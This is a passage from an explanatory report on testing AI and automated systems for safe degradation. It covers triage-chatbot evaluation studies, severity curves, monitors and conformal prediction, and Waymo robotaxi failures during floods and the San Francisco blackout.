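News coverage focused on the missed emergencies. Healthcare Brew (2026), for example, reported that the chatbot had failed to send users to the emergency room in 52% of cases that clinicians considered emergencies.

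The chatbot made errors in 33 of 64 responses, but those responses covered only two medical conditions. A worsening asthma attack accounted for 28 of the errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the other five. In the asthma case, the chatbot noted an early sign of failing breathing but discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

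The researchers also tested the chatbot on four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. All 128 responses were correct. Adding them to the original 64 lowers the error rate from 52% to 17%, so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers included.

The 16 variants add little independent evidence. A reviewer pointed out in the journal's *Peer Review File* that the chatbot wasn't really being tested 960 times if the variations hardly affected its answers. The 64 responses are equivalent to about four independent ones if answers about the same condition have a correlation of 0.5, according to the clustering formula used earlier for earthquake calls.

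A finding about suicide risk is harder to dismiss. When one invented patient described suicidal thoughts, the chatbot showed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 variants. When the researchers added normal laboratory results, the banner appeared in none. The patient was in the same danger both times, so this is a fault whatever the correct triage level is. The banner appeared at least once in only four of the 14 cases about suicidal thoughts, which were seven scenarios in two versions each.

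According to the medical news site Pulse, OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates the model. The first objection has some merit, because the instructions reproduced in the study's supplement required the chatbot to choose one letter even if it would normally have asked a question first.

### The same cases in four formats

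Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, took the 60 cases without the other variants and gave them to six newer models. They used either the original wording or a rewrite in the style of a patient's message, and asked for either a letter or an ordinary written answer. On the four cases that had produced the 52%, the share of answers scored as not urgent enough was:

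| | Answer as a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Patient-style wording | 21% | 50% |

Every low score in the patient-style free-text group was a C. For the diabetic patient without test results, the models typically said that this looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check blood sugar and ketones now and see someone today. They also told the patient to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The AI judges that converted the answers into letters scored only the main recommendation, so advice to see someone today, or immediately under those conditions, often became "within 24 to 48 hours". The models chose D every time when they were asked for a letter about the same message.

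Format can also push the result the other way. In a smaller experiment with a different asthma case, which AI models had written under a doctor's direction, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a lettered answer and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. An earlier version of the paper concluded from such results that natural conversation improves the models' performance, but the researchers withdrew that general claim after the larger test.

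The doctors also disagreed. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that no experienced clinician would delay treatment for the cases their chatbot got wrong. The doctor who audited answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues thought C was appropriate for the asthma patient without test results. That is one doctor's opinion, but this patient's case accounted for 15 of the original 33 errors.

The two studies measured different things. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health itself on 9–11 January 2026, when it ran on a version of GPT-5 mini. Their results support the claim that it underestimated a worsening asthma attack when forced to choose a letter, but not that it misses half of all emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not ChatGPT Health. They showed that format can triple a measured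 error rate, but not that ChatGPT Health was safe. The models also gave new answers in each format, so their advice may have changed along with the scoring. Developers have since released much stronger models, and neither study shows how those would perform.

### Checks for any test on extremes

A test needs to include cases in which nothing terrible happens. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would get every emergency right, just as the rival forecaster looked good on outcomes of 4. Cai and colleagues allowed for this by testing six models on 50 urology cases, half of which needed emergency care. Always recommending emergency care would have been right 50% of the time, while the models averaged 89%.

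Newer models can be both more cautious and more precise. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that, on questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk answers, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. ChatGPT-5.5 also had the lowest rate of excessive urgency across all its answers (5.3%), so it did not do better on high-risk questions by treating every case as an emergency.

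A test should let people use the system as they would in real life. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 37% of the free-text answers asked the patient a question, but the test ended before the patient could reply. They recommend writing the patient's replies in advance, so that every model can ask questions and get the same answers. More realistic use could make the results better or worse. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite research in which real users left out symptoms and misapplied correct advice, and Healthcare Brew mentions an earlier British study in which ordinary chatbots triaged most users wrongly.

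Testers should also publish how often their experts disagreed, and score the system under each defensible answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues' auditor re-examined 15 contested answers and chose a level within the official range for only six. If a model passes under one doctor's labels and fails under another's, the doctors need to settle their disagreement before anyone blames the model. Testers should treat the two weather references the same way, except that researchers can check those against weather stations.

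Finally, a score means little without the score of whatever the system would replace. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, ChatGPT 4o agreed with doctors about 76.1% of children, compared with 53.1% for the nurses and 47.0% for Grok 3. Without the nurses' score, 76.1% might seem too low to be safe.

The baseline should be the best version of the existing system. Weather services usually correct their raw ensembles statistically before using them, and Wessel and colleagues found that a standard correction improved the physics ensemble's Brier score for record heat by 14%. Against the corrected forecasts, the AI systems' leads of 24% and 21% shrink to about 12% and 8%. In the invented dispatch centre's simulated earthquake, the model flagged only about 14 of 100 callers in mortal danger. Nobody can say how bad that is until dispatchers have worked through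 the same calls at the same speed with only their script.

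## What safe degradation means and how to test for it

In the invented dispatch centre's simulated earthquake, the model flagged 14 of every 100 callers in mortal danger, missed 10 and never processed the other 76. The harm depends partly on what dispatchers see. If the screen marks the 76 calls as "not analysed", dispatchers know to rely on their script. If it stays blank, as it does for a harmless call, they may assume the caller is safe. More callers are likely to die in the second case, even though the model is equally accurate in both.

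A system degrades safely if its performance declines gradually or with a warning, and the decline leaves people in a tolerable state. A gradual decline gives staff time to react, and a warning alerts them that they need to. A slow decline that nobody notices can do more harm than a crash, because a crash is obvious. A warning is of little use if no dispatcher is free to act on it. Somebody therefore has to write down what "tolerable" means before the test. Dam engineers, for example, set a limit in advance that accepts severe damage but no release of the reservoir.

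Engineers use several related terms, not always consistently. Applied to the dispatch model in an earthquake, they mean roughly this:

| Term | Meaning | The dispatch model in an earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Performance holds | It still flags 90% of life-threatening calls |
| Fail-safe | The system stops in a harmless state | It switches off and tells staff to use the script |
| Fail-operational | The system keeps up a reduced service | It checks calls for cardiac arrest and nothing else |
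| Resilience | The system recovers and adapts | It is back to normal within an hour, and engineers add servers before the next aftershock |

Fail-safe and fail-operational designs are two ways of degrading safely. A robust system can tolerate more before it needs either, but every system has conditions it can't handle. Resilience is mostly about recovering after a failure, so a resilient system may still hurt people before it recovers.

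### No state is safe everywhere

Stopping is the usual fail-safe for a single robotaxi. It is harmless on a quiet street, but a car that stops in front of a fire station may hold up a fire engine, and stopping works badly when a hundred cars do it at once. In April 2026, a malfunction left more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis standing in traffic in the Chinese city of Wuhan, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026).

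Moving out of the way can be just as wrong. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. It recalled 3,067 vehicles and knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The fix may not have worked, because NHTSA is now investigating further incidents with school buses, most of which happened after it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

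The same applies to software that only gives advice. A triage tool that stops issuing warnings is safe if the staff know it has stopped, but otherwise they may wait for a warning before acting.

Testers can deal with this by listing the states in which a system may end up and judging each one in several settings. For a robotaxi, part of the list might look like this:

| | Quiet street | Outside a fire station | Road with rising water |
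|---|---|---|---|
| Stops where it is | Safe | May block fire engines | Dangerous for anyone inside |
| Continues slowly | Safe | Usually safe | Dangerous if the water gets deeper |
| Pulls over | Safe | Safe if it clears the exit | Safe only on higher ground |

No row is safe all the way across, so a specification that says only "the vehicle shall stop" will be wrong somewhere.

### Cliff edges

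The term "cliff edge" comes from nuclear safety, where it means a small change in conditions that abruptly puts a plant into a severely abnormal state. For example, a wave that stops just short of a power station's buildings does little harm, but one slightly higher can flood the emergency generators and leave the reactors without cooling. Flooding knocked out the generators at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, when the tsunami was far higher than the plant's designers had allowed for.

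SGH's *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024) lists lessons from that accident, including that plants need enough margin to avoid cliff edges when hazards are worse than those in the design. A draft safety guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2019) describes an evaluation that measures these margins and looks for possible cliff edges. For flooding, that means looking for the water level at which the plant can no longer withstand the flood.

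With poor audio, unfamiliar injuries and a broken data link, the invented dispatch centre's servers run out of capacity at 2.4 times the normal number of calls. If the worst winter storm on record brought twice the normal number, the centre's margin is 20%.

Beyond that point, the outcome depends on a design choice that would make no difference on an ordinary day. In the simpler case of a surge with clear audio and both links working, the servers can handle about 14 times the normal number of calls. At 16 times, the load is about 44 calls at once and the capacity is 40. If the program puts all the audio in one queue and processes it in order, it falls behind by about one minute in every nine. After 36 minutes it is four minutes behind, which is as long as a typical call. Most alerts then appear after the caller has hung up, so a load 11% above capacity makes the model almost useless.

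Suppose instead that the program analyses the first 40 calls and marks any others as "not analysed". It now skips one call in ten and handles the rest on time. With the same servers and model, a few lines of code have made performance decline gradually under heavy load instead of collapsing.

### Plotting a severity curve

A severity curve shows a system's performance against how bad the conditions are. Testers can produce one in three steps, using scenarios from any of the sources described earlier:

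1. Choose a severity scale. It should run from an ordinary day to something worse than the worst event the centre expects, in quantities that testers can control, such as calls per hour or the share of words lost on a bad line.
2. Run the system at each step on several different scenarios. A score of 80% could mean that the model caught 80% of emergencies in each of 20 simulated earthquakes, or all of them in 16 earthquakes and none in the other four. Testers should therefore report the worst result as well as the average.
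3. Plot the results, and test again between any two points that are far apart. If performance collapses somewhere between 8 and 16 times the normal number of calls, three more tests, each in the middle of the remaining range, will narrow the drop to a gap of one (between 13 and 14 times, say).

Choosing the scale is the hardest part. Testers need a curve for each stress and another for the stresses combined, and a scale can still leave out the variable that matters. Waymo's 2026 flood fault, described below, concerned roads with higher speed limits, so a test that varied only water depth on slow streets could have missed it.

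Performance may not fall steadily either. One of the intensive-care models that Pias and colleagues tested did much better on patients with several critical signs than on those with only one. A curve that rises and falls is still useful, but a system that passes at step five might fail at step three.

Testers then take four measurements. The first is the steepest drop between neighbouring steps, which shows whether there is a cliff edge and where.

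Testers also measure how much warning people get before performance drops. In the queue example, the delay grows for 36 minutes before most of the alerts become useless, so a program that displays the delay could give dispatchers half an hour's notice. Without the display, they would get no notice, even though the computer already has the information.

The share of silent errors is the proportion of mistakes that reach staff with no sign that anything is wrong. In the simulated earthquake, the model failed to flag 86 of 100 callers in mortal danger. If the screen labels the 76 calls that the servers never processed, ten errors are silent, or about 12%. If it doesn't, all 86 are. (A program could avoid silent errors entirely by labelling every call "uncertain", so testers also have to count unnecessary warnings.)

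Finally, they measure the time to recover, which can be much longer than the event itself. Suppose the centre's staff can handle 100 calls an hour and receive 160 an hour for two hours. By the end, 120 callers are waiting. If calls then return to the normal 42 an hour, the staff reduce the queue by 58 an hour and need about two more hours to clear it. An aftershock during those two hours would add calls to the existing queue, much as Türkiye's second earthquake came when the Earthquake Network app was already overloaded.

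### Two systems compared

Suppose the centre is choosing between two models. The scores below are the percentages of life-threatening calls each model flags in time, and the third column shows how common each kind of condition is.

| Step | Conditions | Share of life-threatening calls | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary day | 90% | 98% | 95% |
| 2 | Busy holiday, twice the calls | 8% | 97% | 93% |
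| 3 | Winter storm, three times the calls, some poor lines | 1.5% | 96% | 90% |
| 4 | Citywide power cut, five times the calls, many poor lines | 0.4% | 95% | 86% |
| 5 | Earthquake, ten times the calls, poor lines, unfamiliar injuries, one data link lost | 0.1% | 20% | 80% |
| | Weighted average | | 97.8% | 94.7% |

System A's average is 0.90 × 98 + 0.08 × 97 + 0.015 × 96 + 0.004 × 95 + 0.001 × 20 = 97.8%. An ordinary test would mostly contain calls from the first two steps, so A would score about three percentage points higher than B, and the test would not reveal A's 75-point drop between steps four and five. System B never loses more than six points from one step to the next. B would have the higher average only if earthquake calls made up at least about 5% of the total, 50 times their actual share.

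Whether the centre should buy B also depends on how rare earthquakes are. The centre takes 18,250 life-threatening calls a year. If it has one earthquake every ten years, the table implies about 183 such calls during that earthquake, of which A would miss 146 and B 37. Over the same ten years, B would miss about 5,700 more calls than A in all other conditions. Choosing B for its gentler slope therefore makes sense only if a miss during the earthquake does more than 52 times as much harm as a miss at any other time.

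Misses in an earthquake are probably more harmful than ordinary misses, because dispatchers have less time to catch them. But they would be 52 times as harmful only if dispatchers caught nearly all of the model's ordinary misses, and in Copenhagen's 2014 recordings dispatchers had recognised only 10 of the 146 cardiac arrests that the model missed.

The centre can do better by using A and switching it off before step five. If dispatchers with only their script can identify 70% of life-threatening calls in an earthquake, this arrangement averages 97.85%, more than either system alone. The severity curve makes this possible by showing managers when to switch A off. They would also need to know that 70% is realistic and that the switch will work during an earthquake.

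### Pass marks for the dispatch centre

The centre can turn the curve into requirements by setting a minimum score for each step. The fairest minimum is whatever dispatchers achieve without the model under the same conditions. The managers might settle on these:

| Step | Minimum flagged in time | Most silent misses per 100 life-threatening calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary day | 90% | 10 |
| 2. Busy holiday | 90% | 10 |
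| 3. Winter storm | 85% | 10 |
| 4. Power cut | 80% | 10 |
| 5. Earthquake | 70%, or a completed handover within one minute | 10 |

The specification for an ordinary day allows ten misses in 100. If the limit on silent misses stays at ten during a disaster, the model may get worse only if staff can see which calls it has failed to assess. To prevent it from labelling every call as uncertain, the managers could limit that label to one in 20 ordinary calls.

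System B reaches the minimum score at every step but could still fail. It misses 14 calls in 100 during a power cut and 20 in 100 during an earthquake. If the screen shows all of these as harmless calls, B exceeds the limit on silent misses at both steps. System A fails step five unless it hands over.

The one-minute limit on handover is based on the number of callers at risk. In the simulated earthquake, 100 people in mortal danger phone each hour. During a five-minute handover, about eight of them would reach dispatchers who don't yet know to work without the failing model. During a one-minute handover, one or two would. The clock should start when performance falls below the minimum and stop when dispatchers are working from the script. If it started only when the alarm sounded, a system with a late alarm could appear to hand over quickly.

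These numbers are judgements, and another city might reasonably choose others. The managers should choose them before seeing any results, because it is tempting to call 65% acceptable once that is the result. A pass at step five is weaker evidence than a pass at step one, because each simulated earthquake counts as little more than one trial.

### The San Antonio flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Its sensors detected water that might be too deep to cross. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car "proceeded at reduced speed". Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the water swept it into a creek. Nobody was hurt.

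The car therefore recognised the hazard, which is what most tests of driving systems concentrate on, but responded badly. Slowing down was no better than driving on, because water deep enough to carry a car away will do so at any speed. The car may have slowed instead of stopping because a sudden stop on a fast road risks a collision from behind, and slowing would have been right for a shallow puddle. On a severity scale of water depth, this response is safe at the shallow end but abruptly becomes unsafe at the depth where the tyres lose their grip.

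The car and the company also had some warning. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area that day.

Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its vehicles that can drive without a human because they shared the fault. A flaw in shared software could send dozens of cars into floodwater during the same storm, whereas a human driver who misjudges a flood endangers one car.

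The company first shrank its cars' operating domain as a remedy. On the day of the accident, it began using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that might flood. In May, NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), listed the permanent remedy as still under development.

Restricting where the cars go is a sensible stopgap, but it works only if someone can predict where the water will be. On 20 May, another empty Waymo car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. According to CarScoops, it stayed there for about an hour, until the water went down and a human driver could take over. Waymo's filing indicates that the cars did not yet have a permanent fix, which suggests that the restriction failed. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* instead calls this the failure of a software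 patch.

A passenger gave the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) a more worrying account. Her robotaxi tried to pull over for safety, but it pulled into a flooded church car park and got stuck. About 15 minutes after getting out, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. It then got stuck a third time under a bridge, where AJC reports that she saw other cars get through more easily in the lane with less water. A notification first estimated that roadside help would take 54 minutes. This is one person's account of one journey, but it covers a range of responses. Pulling over was the right manoeuvre, but the car should have done it somewhere that wasn't flooded. Entering the second flood at normal speed was plainly unsafe, and worse than what the San Antonio car had done.

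An hour in standing water is tolerable for an empty car, but whether it is tolerable for a passenger depends on whether the water is rising and whether the doors open. A test that records only "vehicle stopped, no collision" would score the empty and occupied cars the same.

By 21 May Waymo had suspended its service in San Antonio, Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. This was safe degradation at the fleet level, though it came after cars had got stuck.

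### Police hand signals and closed lanes

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each covers 4,488 vehicles. One concerns cars that stopped for a police officer's hand signal but failed to stay stopped. Claims Journal reports that this recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the cars by 6 November.

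The car first responded safely, then abandoned that response. The software likely treated the officer as gone once it could no longer see them. A human driver would normally assume that the last instruction still applied, at least for a while. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a car should do when it loses sight of the person directing traffic. The car can't wait forever, since the officer may have left.

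A test that ends when the car stops could easily miss this fault. A better test would increase the severity by hiding the officer for longer. A lorry could pass between the car and the officer, blocking the car's view for one second, then five, 20 and 60. Testers would record how long the car stays stopped and whether it asks for help before it moves. In the school-bus fault, the cars also stopped correctly and then left a safe state too soon.

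The other recall concerns closed freeway lanes. Rivers reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision. Waymo had already recalled its cars in the summer for driving at speed into freeway construction zones. It said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars either failed to recognise the zones or entered them because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

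California's regulator barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November, and Waymo then withdrew them from freeways across the country while it worked on a fix. This is a good fail-safe for a taxi company, because the worst result for most passengers is a slower journey. A dispatch centre can also switch off its model, but it still has to answer every call, so switching off the model makes callers safer only if staff can manage without it.

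## Backups, monitors and people as fallbacks

A fallback is whatever takes over from a failing model, such as a simpler program, a remote operator or a dispatcher with a script. Before it can take over, a person or monitor has to detect the failure and switch the model off. If a centre detects the failure in 90% of the disasters where the model fails, switches to the fallback in time in 90% of those, and the fallback copes in 90% of the cases where the switch is in time, people are protected in only 73% of those disasters (0.9³).

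### Monitors and abstention

A monitor is a program that checks another system while it runs. One common kind looks for unfamiliar inputs. It might measure how much each new call differs from the most similar calls in the training data, and raise an alarm if the difference is larger than for 99% of ordinary calls. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) cites an experiment in which a monitor like this identified unusual ship movements with few false alarms.

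They also give an example of a system failing to react to unfamiliar conditions. Between 2018 and 2021, Tesla cars using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, were involved in 11 accidents with emergency vehicles stopped on the highway.

A monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs can raise false alarms and miss real emergencies. It could flag a call about a stubbed toe because the caller speaks a rare dialect, yet miss a call about a sudden headache, which may be a brain haemorrhage, because the call resembles hundreds of harmless ones.

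A model can also abstain, giving no answer and passing the case to a person when its confidence is below a threshold. Suppose a dispatch centre receives 1,000 calls on an ordinary day and its model abstains on 5% of them, or 50 calls. If an earthquake brings ten times as many calls and the model abstains on 40% of them, dispatchers receive 4,000 uncertain calls a day, 80 times the usual number.

Abstention also works only if the model's confidence is low when its prediction is wrong. One of the intensive-care models that Pias and colleagues tested assigned almost zero risk to 15 cases of severe brain injury, so a rule to abstain at low confidence would not have caught any of them.

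### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of possible answers that has a guaranteed error rate. Suppose the dispatch centre wants sets that contain the correct diagnosis 95% of the time:

1. Developers take 999 past calls that the model did not train on and whose diagnosis is known.
2. They give each call a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means the model did badly.
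3. They sort the scores and find the 950th smallest. Say it is 0.92.
4. For a new call, the program lists every diagnosis that would score 0.92 or less, meaning every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 8%.

If the model gives a new call a 70% probability of a broken bone, 20% of a stroke, 6% of a panic attack and 4% of a seizure, the set is "broken bone or stroke".

If the new call comes from the same source as the 999, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 1,000th among the thousand. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950, in which case the set contains the correct diagnosis. With n calls and a permitted error rate of α, the developers use the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but its sets are too long to be much use.

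Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, the condition that makes every rank equally likely. The model may give a crush injury a probability of only 2% because its training data included hardly any. The score is then 0.98, above the 0.92 cutoff, so the set leaves out the correct diagnosis. If 30% of earthquake calls score above the cutoff, the sets labeled "95%" on the screen are wrong 30% of the time.

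The guarantee is also an average over all callers. Bellotti and Zhao give an invented example in which sets meant to be right 90% of the time are right for 94% of men but only 85% of women. Developers can calibrate each group separately. In the researchers' experiment on photographs of skin lesions, this brought the results for smaller groups closer to the promised rate but made the sets larger. Separate calibration also requires past calls from every group, and a city that has not had an earthquake has no calls from earthquake victims.

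Engineers can still use the broken guarantee as an alarm, because if the scores' ranks are no longer evenly spread, the data have changed. One method works like a bet with an imaginary starting stake of 1. The program multiplies the stake by 4 whenever a call is among the oddest 5% by past standards, and by 0.842 otherwise. On ordinary calls the bet breaks even on average (0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1), so the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100.

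If an earthquake makes half the calls odd, the stake typically reaches 100 after about eight calls, which takes just over a minute at ten times the normal volume. If the program measures oddness from the calls alone, it doesn't have to wait for diagnoses. The bet has to be restarted regularly because the stake shrinks during long quiet periods. Restarting every hour would produce at most one false alarm every four days or so.

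### Runtime assurance

In runtime assurance, engineers pair a complex controller that they can't fully verify with a simple one that they can. A monitor measures how close the system is to a safety limit, and the simple controller takes over before the system reaches it. Some F-16 fighter jets have such a system, in which the pilot takes the place of the complex controller. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it level and pulls up.

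The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still prevent the accident. Suppose a robotaxi is driving towards a flooded stretch of road at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph). Its emergency braking takes half a second to start and then slows the car by 5 metres per second every second. The distance it needs is

speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking) = 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 metres.

The engineers therefore set the monitor to switch 30 metres before the water. But if heavy rain halves the tyres' grip, the car needs 52.5 metres to stop and enters the water at about 24 mph, even though the monitor, switch and brakes have all met their specifications.

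The dispatch centre's simple controller could be a program that lists calls in order of arrival and moves up any that a dispatcher marks as urgent. It would be much cruder than the model, but testers could check every rule in an afternoon. The centre would also need a rule for switching back to the model. If the model switches off above 100 calls an hour and on again below 100, it could go on and off every few minutes, and dispatchers wouldn't know which procedure to follow. Keeping it off until calls have stayed below 70 an hour for half an hour would prevent this.

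Runtime assurance also needs a simple, safe action to fall back on. For Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco, the action was to wait for a person to answer.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car that is unsure may first ask a remote assistant for confirmation. According to Axios, the assistant advises the car but does not take control of it. Asking for confirmation is a form of abstention, and it normally takes little time.

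Waymo (2026) gave its account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The city replied with SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the police, the fire department and the 911 centre. Together they give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Some signals are already dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable problems |
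| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation, where a Waymo car is blocking traffic, and have to move it |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts returning cars to its depots because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and the remote assistants fall behind |
| 17:14 | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stalled Waymo car stops on the way |
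| 17:28 | City staff first phone Waymo about the ambulance |
| 17:32 | Dispatchers send firefighters to a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of the crews |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service, and city staff phone again about the ambulance |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports about robotaxis than at any other time that day |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. One of the city's public transport vehicles lost 41 minutes behind a stalled Waymo car.

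The city's staff had their own fallback, a hotline that Waymo runs for emergency services. Dispatchers phoned it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the streets.

Thirty-one calls in five hours is only about one every ten minutes. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. One event had overwhelmed two services that looked separate. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Waymo's Sam Cooper conceded at the hearing that "we did not perform well".

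The city's records can't show how much of the disruption the robotaxis caused, because the blackout itself congested traffic and reduced rail service. SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes the true number was much higher, because staff put other work ahead of paperwork during the emergency.

### 1,593 stoppages, not 1,500 cars

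According to Waymo, 829 of its cars drove in the area affected by San Francisco's December power outage between noon and 11 p.m., and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. That averages almost two stops per car, though some cars may have had none and others several. SFCTA misreads this data when it states that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, correctly reports nearly 1,600 stoppages.

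The size of the company's fleet at the time also makes 1,500 stalled cars implausible. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) puts the whole fleet at just over 2,500 cars across five metropolitan areas.

In more than 96% of the 1,593 stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, at least 63 cases. Some stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge, so the total overstates the trouble with dark signals. But it also counts a two-minute stop the same as a two-hour stop. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote staff it had for each car. It had at first withheld even the number of stops as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

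The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They might well have scored highly if tested one at a time at single signals. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The confirmation requests had worked during smaller outages. Waymo said it had introduced them early in its deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale.

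### Twenty operators and 3,000 requests

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a fallback can work for years and then fail within minutes. Suppose a robotaxi company has 20 remote operators who each clear one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour between them. Normal demand is 300 an hour, so the operators are idle three-quarters of the time, and a manager might reasonably think the team is too large. A blackout then brings 3,000 requests an hour, and the backlog grows by 1,800 an hour:

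| Time since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 150 | 7.5 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 900 | 45 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1,800 | 90 minutes |
| 2 hours | 3,600 | 3 hours |

If demand returns to normal after the first hour, the operators need another two hours to clear the backlog.

The table assumes a fleet of several thousand cars, because a car that is waiting doesn't make new requests. In a fleet of 800, the queue could never exceed 800. But 20 operators could answer each car only about once every 40 minutes, so a journey past six dark signals could take four hours.

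The checks protect individual cars on an ordinary day, but in a blackout they could do more harm than the crashes they prevent. Suppose one check in 10,000 prevents a crash. Without checks, 3,000 uncertain crossings an hour would lead to about one crash every three hours. With checks, 1,800 cars are standing at intersections after an hour. If one in 600 of those cars blocks an ambulance, three ambulances are stuck.

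The company would need 50 operators to cover the worst hour, and most of them would normally have nothing to do. It could instead keep 40 more on call. If they start work after 30 minutes, the enlarged team can handle 3,600 requests an hour and would need another hour and a half to clear the 900 already waiting.

Answering the most urgent requests first costs less than adding operators. If 5% of requests come from cars that are blocking emergency routes, that is 150 an hour, and the original 20 operators could answer those almost at once while the other cars wait. This helps only if the company can identify the blocking cars, which may require the city to share where ambulances are going.

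Waymo's main remedies were to detect a surge sooner and to reduce the number of requests. An alert now sounds when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. In the invented example, an alert after five minutes would leave 150 cars waiting instead of 1,800. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, and Wang says cars in a marked region no longer need to contact remote assistance about dark signals.

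This should prevent the same queue from forming, but it also removes the human check when street conditions are most unusual. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, and a car that treated such an intersection as a four-way stop could drive off against an officer's signal. Eleven months later, Waymo recalled its cars because some had not stayed stopped for an officer. Testers would therefore have to run the new blackout setting with police, pedestrians and impatient drivers in the simulated intersections, and with hundreds of cars using it at once.

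### From a late pause to an early one

Other events soon overloaded the fleet in ways that a setting for dark traffic signals could not fix. On 4 July 2026, traffic after a fireworks display trapped dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco's Presidio, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power and needed towing. A car can wait safely only as long as its battery lasts, and the batteries of cars stuck in the same jam may run out at about the same time. Lurie then asked California for robotaxi standards covering emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

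A storm flooded several parts of the city on the morning of 18 November 2026. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Elsewhere, a passenger spent an hour and a half in a car that had pulled over more than ten times. He could no longer reach Waymo's support staff and suspected that too many people were calling. Stopping short of the water was better than driving into a flood, as the car in San Antonio had done in April. But the stops again blocked traffic, and passengers may again have needed more help than the staff could give.

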